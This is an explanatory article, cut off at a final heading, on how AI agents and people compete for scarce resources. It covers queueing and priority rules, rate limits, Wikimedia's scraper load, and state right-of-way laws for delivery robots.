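# When AI agents and people compete for the same scarce resources

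## What it means for an agent and a person to compete

An AI agent is a software system or robot that pursues a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Agents now compare prices, book appointments, write code and carry parcels. To do this they use servers, places on waiting lists, colleagues' time and hallways, which people need too. When there is not enough for both at once, one has to wait. Engineers and lawmakers settled versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, but mostly when the parties were all machines or all people.

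A delivery robot taking a meal upstairs reaches an apartment building's elevator at the same moment as a resident, and the elevator has room for only one of them. The elevator is a resource, meaning something a party needs in order to finish what it is doing. It is scarce because demand at this moment exceeds what it can serve, though the same elevator is not scarce at three in the morning. The robot and the resident are in contention, which means that at least two parties want a resource that cannot serve them all at once. Yielding means letting another party use a contested resource first, by waiting, slowing down or releasing it. The robot would yield by holding back, or by backing out if it had already rolled in. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The robot's principal is the delivery company and, through it, the customer waiting for the meal.

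*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) defines such a clash formally. Each party has a set of possible actions and a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of the parties' actions. A conflict of interests exists when no single combination gives every party its highest number. For two parties, this means that arg max u₁ and arg max u₂, the sets of combinations that suit each of them best, have no member in common. The robot and the resident have a conflict of interests over the elevator because each does best by riding while the other waits. The paper adds a less strict, more practical test, under which there is no conflict if one party's best course is acceptable to everyone else. A resident who is still sorting through the mail may not mind if the robot goes ahead, in which case there is no conflict under this second test.

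### What runs short

What an agent's principal loses when the agent yields depends on how the resource runs short. A concert ticket is gone once someone buys it, so if an agent lets a fan take the last one, its principal misses the concert. Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, only becomes congested. Pages load slowly for everyone while demand is high, and an agent that pauses for a minute gets its data about a minute later. Unused capacity can't be saved for later, though, so an agent that pauses when no person needs the connection helps nobody. Reviewers' time is scarce because nobody can expand the supply quickly. A company can often rent more bandwidth the same day, but training a second person to judge a tax filing or a change to a payment system takes months or years. Until then, each hour the reviewer spends on one submission leaves less time for the others.

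Most everyday contention between agents and people concerns queues, bandwidth, rate limits, human attention or physical access.

A person and an agent can be in the same queue without either being able to see it. Suppose a clinic posts cancelled appointments on its website at irregular times. One patient checks the page over lunch, but another patient's agent checks it every few seconds and takes the slot.

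An agent and a person compete for bandwidth when, for example, an agent downloading a small museum's entire image catalogue for a design student slows the website to a crawl for a reader. The number of visits can be a poor guide to the load in such cases. According to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026), bots accounted for roughly 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but only about 35% of pageviews. The article attributes the foundation's surge in bandwidth to scrapers collecting training data, so these figures aren't evidence about agents doing tasks for people, but they do show that a minority of visits can take up a lot of capacity.

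A rate limit caps how many requests one party may make in a given time. Suppose a research group shares one account with a weather-data service that allows 1,000 requests an hour. An agent comparing forecasts uses them all by 9:10, and a researcher who wants a single reading at 9:30 gets an error message. The service chose this limit and could raise it tomorrow, or count agents and people separately. Physical limits are harder to change. The owner of an apartment building, for example, cannot easily add a second elevator shaft.

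When an agent and a person compete for someone's attention, the person whose attention they want has interests too. Suppose a programmer asks a senior colleague to check a change before the end of the day, but an agent has added thirty changes to the colleague's list overnight. The colleague has to do the reviewing, whichever request comes first. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, complains of employees who send colleagues AI-generated emails or code that they have not read themselves. Brady (2026), in *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web*, reports that he calls these "slop grenades", and also reports an estimate that workers spend an average of 3.4 hours a month revising such output.

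Physical access covers elevators, doorways, ramps and sidewalks. Mistakes in sharing these spaces can injure people, whereas a slow web page rarely does. For example, a delivery robot and a man with a walking frame may meet where a parked van has left room for only one of them to pass. Law and custom deal with many such meetings through right of way, a rule for who may proceed and who must wait when two paths conflict.

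### How an agent differs from a human rival

People have always competed with one another for places in line and room on the street. An AI agent changes that competition in four ways.

An agent acts faster than a person. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which manages traffic for more than a fifth of the web, likes the example of someone shopping for a camera. In the version given in TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026), a person might check five retailers, while an agent could examine 5,000 sites. Speed matters because it makes the order of arrival depend on whose software is quickest, which has little to do with who has made an effort or who needs the thing most.

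An AI agent's operator can run a hundred copies of it for little more than the price of the computing time, but a person can stand in only one line at a time. A rule that gives every party an equal share will therefore give the most to whoever runs the most copies.

Waiting ten minutes can harm a person but does little or no harm to the agent itself, which does not get tired, lose pay or turn up late to collect a child from school. Agents can also make queues longer, because people give up when a wait gets too long and an agent can stay in line indefinitely. The delay may still harm the agent's principal, as it does the customer with the cold meal.

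Finally, an agent usually acts for someone who is absent. The resident at the elevator can see a neighbour on crutches and make room, but cannot see the robot's customer on the ninth floor. The robot's claim to the elevator is derivative, meaning that it exists only because the robot is doing a task for a person. With the customer absent, the people at the elevator may not know how much a delay would hurt the customer, and the robot may not have that information either.

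All four differences are greatest for software agents. A delivery robot is no faster than a resident in a hallway, each additional robot costs real money, and a waiting robot takes up floor space that somebody else may need. But its principal is just as absent as a software agent's, and it can wait almost as easily. A rule designed for web servers may therefore work badly in a corridor.

### How much web traffic is automated

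Web traffic is the best-known measure of how far this has gone. In early June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic online, which he had once expected to happen at the end of 2027. Tech Times reported that Cloudflare's data attributed 57.5% of requests for web content to automated systems and 42.5% to people. Prince called the data "a bit messy".

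The 57.5% counts all bots, and AI agents are only some of them. Cloudflare scores each request, and according to its *Glossary*, a score from 1 to 29 means the request is likely automated, while 30 or more means it is likely human. Search-engine crawlers, monitoring tools, scrapers and agents all fall in the automated range. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, mistakenly attributes the entire share to AI agents, though the error is understandable because Prince's own announcement credited "agentic traffic". Cloudflare also breaks down crawler requests by purpose. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's blog, found that 52% of these requests in June 2026 were for AI training. A training crawler gathers text for a future model, so no particular person is waiting for the page it fetches.

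The bot share depends just as much on which requests are counted. By default, Cloudflare's chart counts only requests for HTML pages and leaves out images, scripts, fonts and calls between programs. When all web requests are counted, people still make the majority. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), by the website-data firm TechnologyChecker, uses later Cloudflare figures, retrieved on October 1, 2026. It puts bots at 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter, up from 30.13% a year earlier. A person's browser fetches many images and scripts with each page, and bots often skip them, which probably explains much of the gap between 35% and 57%. The "almost 60%" that Brady gave in September refers to coverage from July, so it is not a newer measurement.

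It is harder to say how much of this is agents running errands for people. In the same third-quarter data, Cloudflare attributed 3.66% of AI crawling to users' actions, 47.62% to training and 38.86% to mixed purposes. The 3.66% figure may be too low, because the mixed category can include errands and an agent using an ordinary browser can look like a person. HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm cited in Fortune (2026), found that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms rose 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. Such traffic could still be a small share of the total if it started from a tiny base. Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, predicted in August that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years if current trends continue. He added that his predictions have been wrong before, and Cloudflare sells services for managing this traffic.

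The traffic figures establish that automated requests are now common enough for site owners to need some rule about them, but they don't measure how much agents and people compete for capacity. A request to an idle server takes nothing from anyone, while a single agent can make a site with little capacity too slow for people to use.

### Three candidate rules

One possible rule is people first, under which an agent yields whenever it and a person contend for the same resource. Its simplest form is strict priority, where no lower-class request starts while a higher-class request is waiting. At the elevator, the robot stays put as long as any resident is waiting. The rule is easy to state, and easy to follow at an elevator because robots and residents are easy to tell apart. But at half past eight in the morning, residents keep arriving and the robot never gets in. This is starvation, in which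 a low-priority party waits without limit because others keep going first. The rule also doesn't settle what should happen if a resident calls the elevator from the fourth floor while the robot is already riding up. Making the robot get out there would be preemption, the interruption of a use already under way so that a higher-priority party can have the resource.

Under equal turns, it makes no difference who or what is waiting. The usual version is first come, first served. Another version alternates, with one elevator ride for a resident and then one for a robot. Either way, the robot will get upstairs eventually, and nobody has to judge anyone's reasons. But the rule gives an agent's wait the same weight as a person's, and, more than the other rules, it favors agents that can make requests faster or run many copies of themselves.

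Priority by urgency gives the resource to whichever party would lose more by waiting. Kampik and colleagues give the example of two vehicles, A and B, at a bottleneck that only one can enter. A needs 20 units of time to pass and B needs 10. A vehicle that does not wait scores 1. If A waits for B, it loses 10 units and scores 0.9. If B waits for A, it loses 20 and scores 0.8. If both wait forever, each scores 0, and a crash scores minus infinity. The full procedure first looks for outcomes that neither vehicle could improve for itself by changing only its own action, which rules out the crash and the standstill. It then multiplies the two scores, because Kampik and colleagues wanted some notion of fairness that addition would not bring in. Letting A go first gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and letting B go first gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so A waits. If A were carrying medicine and its 10-unit wait scored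 0.3 as a result, letting A go first would still give 0.8 but letting B go first would give only 0.3, so A would go first.

One party's utility is not directly comparable with another's, so to do the arithmetic, Kampik and colleagues assume a shared system of values that turns consequences into numbers in the same way for everyone. At the elevator, somebody would have to decide how much a minute of the resident's time is worth relative to a minute of the absent customer's. Someone would also have to supply the facts, and a delivery company has an incentive to describe every parcel as urgent.

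The three rules often agree, which makes it easy to mistake one for another. Suppose the robot arrives a few seconds before the resident. If it is carrying a hamburger and the resident is late for a train, the people-first and urgency rules both favour the resident, while first come, first served favours the robot. If it is carrying insulin for a customer who has run out, and the resident is going up to watch television, the urgency rule favours the robot, but the people-first rule still favours the resident.

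## Priority rules for bandwidth, servers and rate limits

Computer operators had to decide whose requests go first long before AI agents existed, and they can calculate how long everyone will wait under each priority rule. For example, a server that can answer 10 requests a second is busy 90% of the time if people send it 2 a second on average and agents send 7. Requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, so most have to wait even though the server can keep up overall.

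### Order of arrival and strict priority

Under first come, first served, the server keeps a single queue and takes the request at the front. A person who clicks a link just after an agent has sent 40 requests waits about four seconds for the server to handle all 40.

Under strict priority, the server keeps one queue for people and another for agents, and it takes from the agents' queue only when the people's queue is empty. Without preemption, an agent's request runs to the end once it has started, so a person whose request arrives partway through has to wait. With preemption, the server sets the agent's request aside as soon as a person's request arrives and returns to it when the people's queue is empty. The server may interrupt the same request several times before finishing it, as Myers points out in the lecture notes *Priority Queueing*.

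### What each rule costs in waiting time

The average wait depends on how much of the server's time each group uses. Let λ₁ be the number of requests people send per second, λ₂ the number agents send, and S the average time one request takes, here 0.1 seconds. People's load is ρ₁ = λ₁S = 0.2, so their requests occupy the server 20% of the time. The agents' load is ρ₂ = λ₂S = 0.7, and the total load is ρ = 0.9. A new request may also arrive while the server is handling another. R is the average time until that earlier request finishes, counting zero if the server is idle.

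Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the waits for strict priority without preemption. A person's request waits for the request in progress and then for any people's requests already in line. If N₁ of them are in line on average, the wait is W₁ = R + N₁S. Little's law, a basic result about queues, says that the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, so N₁ = λ₁W₁. Substituting gives W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, and therefore

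W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

An agent's request waits for the request in progress, for everyone already in either line, and also for people who arrive while it is waiting. Those late arrivals add ρ₁W₂, so W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂. Solving for W₂ gives

W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

In order of arrival, everyone waits R / (1 − ρ).

R depends on how much requests vary in length. The example assumes exponential service times, which means that many requests are short, a few are long, and the time a request has already run doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. A new arrival finds the server busy 90% of the time, and the request in progress then takes another 0.1 seconds on average to finish, so R = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 seconds.

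| Requests per second | Rule | People wait | Agents wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 2, agents 7 | Order of arrival | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| People 2, agents 7 | People first, no preemption | 0.11 s | 1.13 s |
| People 2, agents 7 | People first, with preemption | 0.025 s | 1.15 s |
| People 7, agents 2 | Order of arrival | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| People 7, agents 2 | People first, no preemption | 0.3 s | 3 s |
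| People 7, agents 2 | People first, with preemption | 0.23 s | 3.23 s |
| People 2, agents more than 8 | People first, no preemption | 0.125 s | Grows without limit |

Putting people's requests first delays agents much less when people send a minority of the requests. If people send 2 of the 9 requests, priority cuts their wait by seven-eighths and lengthens the agents' wait by a quarter. If they send 7 of the 9, it cuts their wait by only two-thirds and more than triples the agents' wait.

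The reason is a conservation law that Virtamo credits to the queueing theorist Leonard Kleinrock. As long as the server never interrupts a request or sits idle while work is waiting, the load-weighted sum ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ stays the same whatever order the requests are served in. If all requests take equally long on average, the average wait over all of them is also fixed, at 0.9 seconds in both versions of the example. Priority only moves waiting from one group to the other. With 2 people's requests and 7 agents' requests a second, cutting the average wait for people's requests by one second adds less than a third of a second to the average wait for agents' requests. With the numbers reversed, it adds three and a half seconds.

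If agents' requests take longer than people's, putting people first also lowers the average wait across all requests. Virtamo compares this to the custom of letting someone with a single page go ahead of someone copying a whole report at a photocopier. Suppose people send 2 requests a second that take 0.05 seconds each, and agents send 4 that take 0.2 seconds each. If requests are served in order of arrival, both groups wait 1.65 seconds on average. With people first, people wait 0.18 seconds and agents 1.83, and the average over all requests falls to 1.28.

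In the original example, preemption saves people less than an additional tenth of a second, because the agents' requests are short. It would matter much more if an agent's request could hold the server for a minute. But the formula assumes the server can resume interrupted work exactly where it stopped. If it has to start again, every interruption wastes the time already spent.

Strict priority is most useful when agents ask for more than the server can give, because it keeps people's waits short. Suppose agents send 12 requests a second. The server is now always busy, so R rises to 0.1 seconds, and people wait 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 seconds. They would wait no longer if agents sent 12,000, provided that sorting the requests took no server time. Agents get the remaining 8 requests a second, and their backlog grows by 4 every second. If the server handled requests in order of arrival, everyone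 would share that backlog, and after one minute a new click would wait behind 240 requests, or about 24 seconds.

Small delays can add up when each of an agent's requests needs the answer to the previous one. Yielding delays each request by 0.225 seconds in the first version of the example, so a task with 200 such requests takes 45 seconds longer. In the reversed version it takes seven minutes longer. The formulas assume that requests arrive independently, so agents that send theirs in bursts will wait longer than the times in the table, and so will anyone behind them in a shared queue.

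### Starvation and its remedies

Under strict priority, agents get no service once people alone fill the server, which happens here at 10 requests a second. Agents' waits become very long well before that point. If people sent 9 requests a second and agents sent one every two seconds, a person's request would wait about one second and an agent's about 19. When agents are the ones overloading the server, however, they still complete 8 requests a second.

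One remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority as it waits. The server could, for example, treat each agent's request as though a person had sent it five seconds later. A person's request would then go ahead of an agent's only if it arrived less than five seconds after it. This works well when total demand is below capacity, but badly when agents flood the server. If agents sent 12 requests a second and people sent 2, a person who clicked after a minute of this would wait about 18 seconds, compared with 24 seconds if requests were served in order of arrival and an eighth of a second under strict priority. An operator who uses ageing should therefore also limit how many agent requests can wait, and reject the rest.

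The other common remedy is to guarantee agents a minimum share, such as a tenth of the server's capacity whenever they have requests waiting. In the original example this has almost no effect on people, because agents already use far more than a tenth. It affects people only when their own demand approaches 9 requests a second, and even then agents get no more than one request a second. The equivalent at an elevator would be to let a waiting robot take every tenth ride.

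### Dividing capacity

Weighted fair sharing gives every class a minimum share. Each class has a weight, and while all classes have requests waiting, each gets capacity in proportion to its weight. If people have weight 3 and agents weight 1, people get 7.5 of the server's 10 requests a second and agents get 2.5. Either class can use capacity the other leaves idle, so when people send only 2 requests a second, agents can have 8, just as under strict priority. The two rules differ when people are busiest. If people send 9 requests a second and agents have a backlog, strict priority leaves agents 1 request a second. Weighted sharing leaves them 2.5, but people's queue then grows by 1.5 requests every second.

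Max-min fairness divides capacity among individual users, whether they are people or agents. An allocation is max-min fair if nobody can get more without taking from someone who has the same amount or less. The server starts with equal shares, lets those who need less keep only what they need, and divides the rest equally among the others until nothing is left. Suppose a server can handle 10 requests a second. Two people each want 1 request a second, one agent wants 3 and another wants 12. An equal share is 2.5. The people take 1 each, which leaves 8, or 4 for each agent. The first agent takes 3, and the second gets the remaining 5. The people get everything they asked for, although the rule gives them no special status. If the server handled requests in order of arrival instead, the second agent would get the largest share simply by sending the most requests.

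Equal shares protect people only if the server can tell which requests come from the same user. If the operator of the greedy agent splits it into ten copies that each want 1.2 requests a second, the server counts 13 users and gives each of them 0.77. The people now get less than they need, and the operator's total rises from 5 to 7.7. Max-min fairness therefore needs to count principals, or at least accounts that are hard to create, but many services can identify users only by internet address. Crossref, an organisation that keeps records of scholarly publications, has had this problem. *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) announces new limits that will mainly affect a small number of Crossref users who send large volumes of complex requests from several addresses.

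### Token buckets and rate limits

A rate limit caps a user's requests without comparing them with anyone else's. Many services enforce it with a token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate until it is full. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the request waits or the server refuses it. Over any period of t seconds, a bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r a second lets through at most b + rt requests.

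Suppose the bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one a second. A person opens a page, and the browser sends 15 requests at once for the text and images. All of them go through, and the bucket is full again 15 seconds later, probably before the person has finished reading. An agent that sends 10 requests a second empties the bucket in a little over two seconds. After that, only one of its requests gets through each second.

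Unlike a priority rule, a token bucket applies the same limit whether or not anyone else is waiting. It can refuse an agent when the server is idle, and it can let a hundred agents overload the server because each is within its own limit. The operators of pmwiki.org, a small website, avoid the first problem by applying their limit only when the server's load rises above a threshold. Each address must then leave at least 0.7 seconds between requests and send no more than 10 in 20 seconds. In reply to a complaint by gnuzoo (2025), in *Too many requests*, the operators explained that scrapers using thousands of addresses had at times made the server unresponsive. Even with the threshold, gnuzoo kept seeing the error message on visits they did not consider excessive.

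Many existing limits are based on how fast a person works. The blog post *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans an Agent Saturates in Three Seconds* gives the example of a service that allows 100 requests a minute, more than anyone at a keyboard would need. An agent that makes one request per step and takes 30 milliseconds to plan each step would use the whole allowance in three seconds. Thirty milliseconds is very fast for a planning step. An agent that takes one second would stay within the limit, but two of them running at the same time would exceed it.

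The post proposes a separate bucket for each combination of customer and type of work (interactive use, scheduled jobs or autonomous agents), so that an agent can't use up its own user's allowance. A runaway agent would then slow down only other agents working for the same customer. The service still has to identify which requests come from agents, and an agent has a reason to pass as a person if that gets it more tokens.

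Companies that use language models through a provider often face this problem within their own organisation. Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De report in *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits* that OpenAI caps both the number of requests and the amount of text per minute, and that users who share an organisation's account draw on the same allowance without seeing one another's use. They built a program that collects all of an organisation's requests and decides which to send next, using one token bucket for each cap.

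In the main tests, 30 agent sessions each made 11 calls to an OpenAI model. Some calls ran in parallel, and the session could not continue until they had all finished. The program gave priority to sessions with the fewest calls still outstanding. With a cap of 20 requests a minute and sessions starting at regular intervals, the average session took 479 seconds, compared with 729 seconds when requests were handled in order of arrival. The slowest sessions gained almost nothing, as the time within which 95% of sessions finished fell only from 831 to 828 seconds. When each session retried on its own after a refusal, the average was 745 seconds, and across the tests with this cap there were about six times as many refusals as with a shared queue.

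All of these sessions belonged to agents, so the experiment does not measure the effect on people. It suggests, however, that agents can recover some of the time they lose by yielding. The conservation law fixes the average wait per request, but a principal cares about when the whole task is done, and a better order among the agents' own requests can finish it sooner. Order mattered little without contention. Under OpenAI's normal, much higher limits, with 200 sessions starting a quarter of a second apart, the priority rule was slightly slower than order of arrival, at 99 seconds against 94. When the sessions started in bursts, it was 15% faster.

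### Traffic that uses only spare capacity

The internet has a standard for traffic that always yields to other traffic. *A Lower-Effort Per-Hop Behavior (LE PHB) for Differentiated Services* (Bless, 2019) defines it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the document as RFC 8622. Networks carry data in small units called packets, each with a six-bit label that routers can use to decide how to treat it. A sender labels low-urgency packets 000001. Ideally, a router forwards them only when no other packet is waiting. If a link becomes congested, the router drops them first.

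The abstract lists web crawling by search engines, backups and large software updates among the intended uses. Bless also describes how such traffic could use capacity that networks hold in reserve. Some providers keep their links less than half full so that one link can take over when another fails. Low-urgency packets can use the spare capacity, and ordinary traffic takes priority as soon as it needs it.

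Networks do not have to check whether a sender deserves a low-urgency label, since the label can only slow the sender's own traffic. Senders have a reason to misuse an "urgent" label. But an agent's operator gains nothing by adding the low-urgency label unless a network charges less for such traffic or a site demands it.

The label works only on networks that act on it. Bless recommends that networks that don't support it treat the packets as ordinary traffic, which means they compete with everyone else's, and leave the label in place for later networks to use. Some networks change or erase labels, as Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi discuss in *Considerations for Assigning a New Recommended Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP)*. An older label for low-urgency traffic could have the opposite effect, because some routers gave packets carrying it higher priority than ordinary ones. Bless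 therefore advises senders who want to be sure of yielding to use a transmission method that slows down when it detects congestion.

The standard also covers only the links between computers, so its label doesn't help when a request crosses an empty network but holds up people at an overloaded database. Most of the data in a crawl travels from the site to the crawler, so the standard would make little difference unless the site's server labeled its replies.

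Senders must be able to cope with starvation, because the standard guarantees them no bandwidth. Bless recommends that they resume interrupted transfers and wait longer after each failed attempt, up to a maximum. This suits an agent building an archive overnight, but not one whose principal is on the phone waiting for a train time.

Bless compares the service to background priority in an operating system, which lets a computer run a virus scan or index files while its owner types. The operating system can pause the background program within a fraction of a second and lose almost nothing, because the program's data stay in memory. A cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to the machines in a data centre, often has to stop a low-priority job completely to free a machine. The job then loses everything since it last saved its progress. Preemption therefore loses almost no work on a laptop, drops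 a packet on a network, and can waste hours of computing in a data centre. Agents that frequently save their progress are easier to preempt on any system.

### The load on public sites

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from Wikimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. The servers could handle this, but many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled and filled a few of the Wikimedia Foundation's internet connections for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some users. The video's viewers caused the surge, but scrapers had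 already taken up much of the spare capacity that would normally have absorbed it.

Bots account for a much larger share of the foundation's most resource-intensive traffic than of its pageviews because of how the site stores pages. When many people read the same article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy and can serve it using few resources. Crawlers request large numbers of pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to travel to a main data centre. A limit based only on the number of requests will therefore let crawlers use too much server capacity.

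People also need the main data centres during major news events. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that editors update an article so often during these events that its stored copies quickly go out of date. Crawlers could help readers most by pausing at these times.

The foundation may have made the problem worse by offering no good alternative. The Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, although it tells people to use bulk downloads for Wikipedia's text. Mueller replied that scrapers also fetch material available in bulk, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every site. Both can be right, but a bulk download would at least help those who want to behave well. The foundation's rules at the time allowed automated users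 two simultaneous media downloads and a total of 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files averaged 4 megabytes each, copying them all at that speed would take almost six years.

The clearest recent case of overload involved the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from a public database of facts. Engineers describe it in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's issue tracker. On May 7, 2026, scrapers began sending so many queries that the service timed out for many users. The service had a token-bucket rate limit, but that limit also blocked the foundation's own program for adding new edits to the service's data. The data became out of date, which triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself.

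The engineers then used a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites to identify scrapers, and limited the ones they found. The sample missed one scraper, and the outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they found it in the query service's own records and limited it, and timeouts returned to normal.

Putting people ahead of all automated requests could have made part of this worse, because the updating program is automated and everyone who reads the data depends on it. Operators need a separate class for such programs, with at least as high a priority as people have, and small enough that others cannot use it unnoticed.

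In October, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported the foundation's finding that OpenAI's agents had sent its sites millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of data queries, "potentially contributing" to this outage. The engineers did not name the scrapers' operators in their account, and OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment, so it is unknown how much of the load came from those agents.

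### Separate limits for people and machines

In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation began limiting requests across all its APIs, the interfaces programs use to get data. In its announcement, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), the foundation said the limits should help preserve "preferential access for human and mission-oriented traffic". About a third of API requests came from unidentified sources, and the foundation wanted to reduce that share.

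MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* lists hourly limits of 500 requests for a source identified only by its IP address, 1,000 for a browser whose user has not logged in, and 10,000 for a program that logs in. Programs that a Wikimedia community has approved get higher limits. An agent identified only by its IP address would use up its hourly allowance in 50 seconds if it sent 10 requests a second.

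These limits allow people more requests than anonymous programs, but they allow identified programs ten times as many as anonymous people. That is sensible for a limit, since a person rarely needs 1,000 requests an hour and a useful maintenance program may need many more. The higher limit also gives operators a reason to identify their agents, which the low-urgency network label does not.

A service can limit how fast requests arrive as well as how many it accepts in total. From April 2026, Wikimedia's *Rate limits* allows both browsers and anonymous programs 50,000 requests an hour to one of the foundation's machine-learning services, but browsers may send up to 50 a second and anonymous programs only 15. The higher per-second limit for browsers fits the way people use the web, with a burst of requests when a page loads and then a pause.

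Such limits can still block people. Piotr Gackowski, a volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, complained that two editing tools had effectively stopped working for him when the new limits began. A software engineer at the foundation replied that the foundation did not want to break volunteers' tools but could not tell them apart from commercial scrapers (Kinzler, 2026). The tools would work again if they asked users to log in or ran on the foundation's own servers. Gackowski was making the decisions, but software sent the requests, and Wikimedia could not tell that a person was behind them.

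Companies that run their own agents can assign priority more accurately, because they know what each agent is for. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers to run agents that serve waiting users on separate computing resources from agents that work in the background. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation* warns that otherwise one busy background agent can use up the resources the others need. Agents in the same account still share AI model capacity, so AWS also recommends tracking each agent's use and buying reserved capacity for agents that need quick answers. When there are signs of contention, the system can automatically block low-priority agents from using their tools.

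Separate resources protect people from any surge in background work, but they waste capacity when demand is normal. If the server in the worked example were split into two, with capacity for 2.5 requests a second from people and 7.5 from agents, people would wait 1.6 seconds and agents about 1.9. Both groups wait only 0.9 seconds in a single queue, because each can use capacity the other leaves idle. A shared server with strict priority protects people from a surge almost as reliably and serves them much faster the rest of the time, as long as the server can recognise their requests.

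AWS also ranks some agents above others, rather than simply putting people before agents. An agent answering a waiting customer and an agent compiling next week's report both have derivative claims, but only the first belongs to AWS's high-priority group, because a person is waiting for its answer.

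## Right of way for robots, in law and in people's expectations

A server can put people's requests first only if it can tell them apart from agents' requests. On a sidewalk, anyone can see which party is the robot, and at least three American states have traffic laws that give people the right of way over delivery robots. These laws do not cover elevators and hallways in private buildings, so building owners and robot operators must choose their own rules there. Researchers have begun to test which rules people will accept.

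### A pedestrian's rights, with exceptions

Under Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk has all the rights and duties of a pedestrian in the same circumstances, with two exceptions. It must yield the right of way to pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". The New Hampshire General Court enacted almost the same sentence in 2022, in *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*.

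The rights matter most at a crosswalk, where a driver who would have to stop for a person should also have to stop for a robot. They also let robots legally use the sidewalk. New Hampshire forbids towns to ban delivery robots, though towns may set reasonable restrictions.

The robot has no priority over anyone on foot, even someone who arrives after it. Suppose a robot is halfway through a narrow passage beside a building site when a man enters from the other end. If the robot were a pedestrian, the man would probably let it finish. The robot has to yield, but neither statute specifies how. It might have to back out, which would be preemption, or only to stay out of the passage when it can see somebody coming.

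The robot must give way to people on foot whether it is carrying medicine or a hamburger, and whether or not the person it is working for is present. Both states also apply this duty to mobile carriers, which are cargo robots that stay within 25 feet of their owner. A woman carrying her own shopping home is an ordinary pedestrian, but a mobile carrier following her with the same bags must give way to everyone on foot.

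Texas is stricter than Florida. The Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) requires a robot to follow the rules for pedestrians and yield to all other traffic, but does not give it pedestrians' rights. At a crosswalk, a robot in Texas would have to wait for a turning car, whereas in Florida the driver would have to wait. On a busy road without traffic lights, a Texas robot could be stuck at the curb for a long time.

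If a robot counts as traffic under the Texas wording, two robots that meet must each yield to the other, and on a literal reading neither may move. Kampik and colleagues designed their procedure to prevent this standstill between vehicles at a bottleneck. In practice, the companies' software would have to decide which robot goes first.

Right of way in law depends on who is using a machine rather than on the machine itself, as wheelchairs show. Texas counts a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, even in a powered wheelchair if it cannot go faster than 8 miles an hour. A delivery robot can be about the same size and speed as a powered wheelchair, but the robot has to yield because the wheelchair has a person in it.

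### What counts as unreasonable interference

The word "unreasonably" implies that a robot may interfere with people to some extent. None of the three statutes sets this limit as a distance, a time or a number of people. A robot waiting for a green light at the bottom of a curb ramp has arguably yielded, since it is not going ahead of anyone, but a man in a wheelchair cannot get past it to cross. Texas lawmakers seem to have had cases like this in mind. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 969* only prohibited robots from unreasonably interfering with other traffic. The law as passed also prohibits them from unreasonably obstructing traffic, which more clearly covers a robot standing still.

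The statutes also apply to each robot separately. A robot that makes someone slow down for two seconds is hardly an unreasonable interference. But if sixty robots an hour use the same sidewalk, the people who live there may feel that they have lost part of it, even though no single robot has broken the rule. The duty to yield does not limit how many robots use a sidewalk, though a town could set a separate limit.

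Speed is easier to regulate because a police officer can measure it, without anyone having to judge whether the robot behaved reasonably. New Hampshire and Texas cap robots at 10 miles an hour on sidewalks, about three times walking pace, and Texas lets local authorities lower the cap to 7.

Texas also makes the business that operates the robot responsible for obeying traffic law, unless an employee takes control of it for purposes outside the job. Ordering a delivery does not make a customer the operator. So even though the robot's claim to the sidewalk comes partly from the customer, the company alone has the duty to yield. This seems sensible, because the company chooses the software and the customer cannot know how the robot behaves on the way.

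### The unfinished international standard

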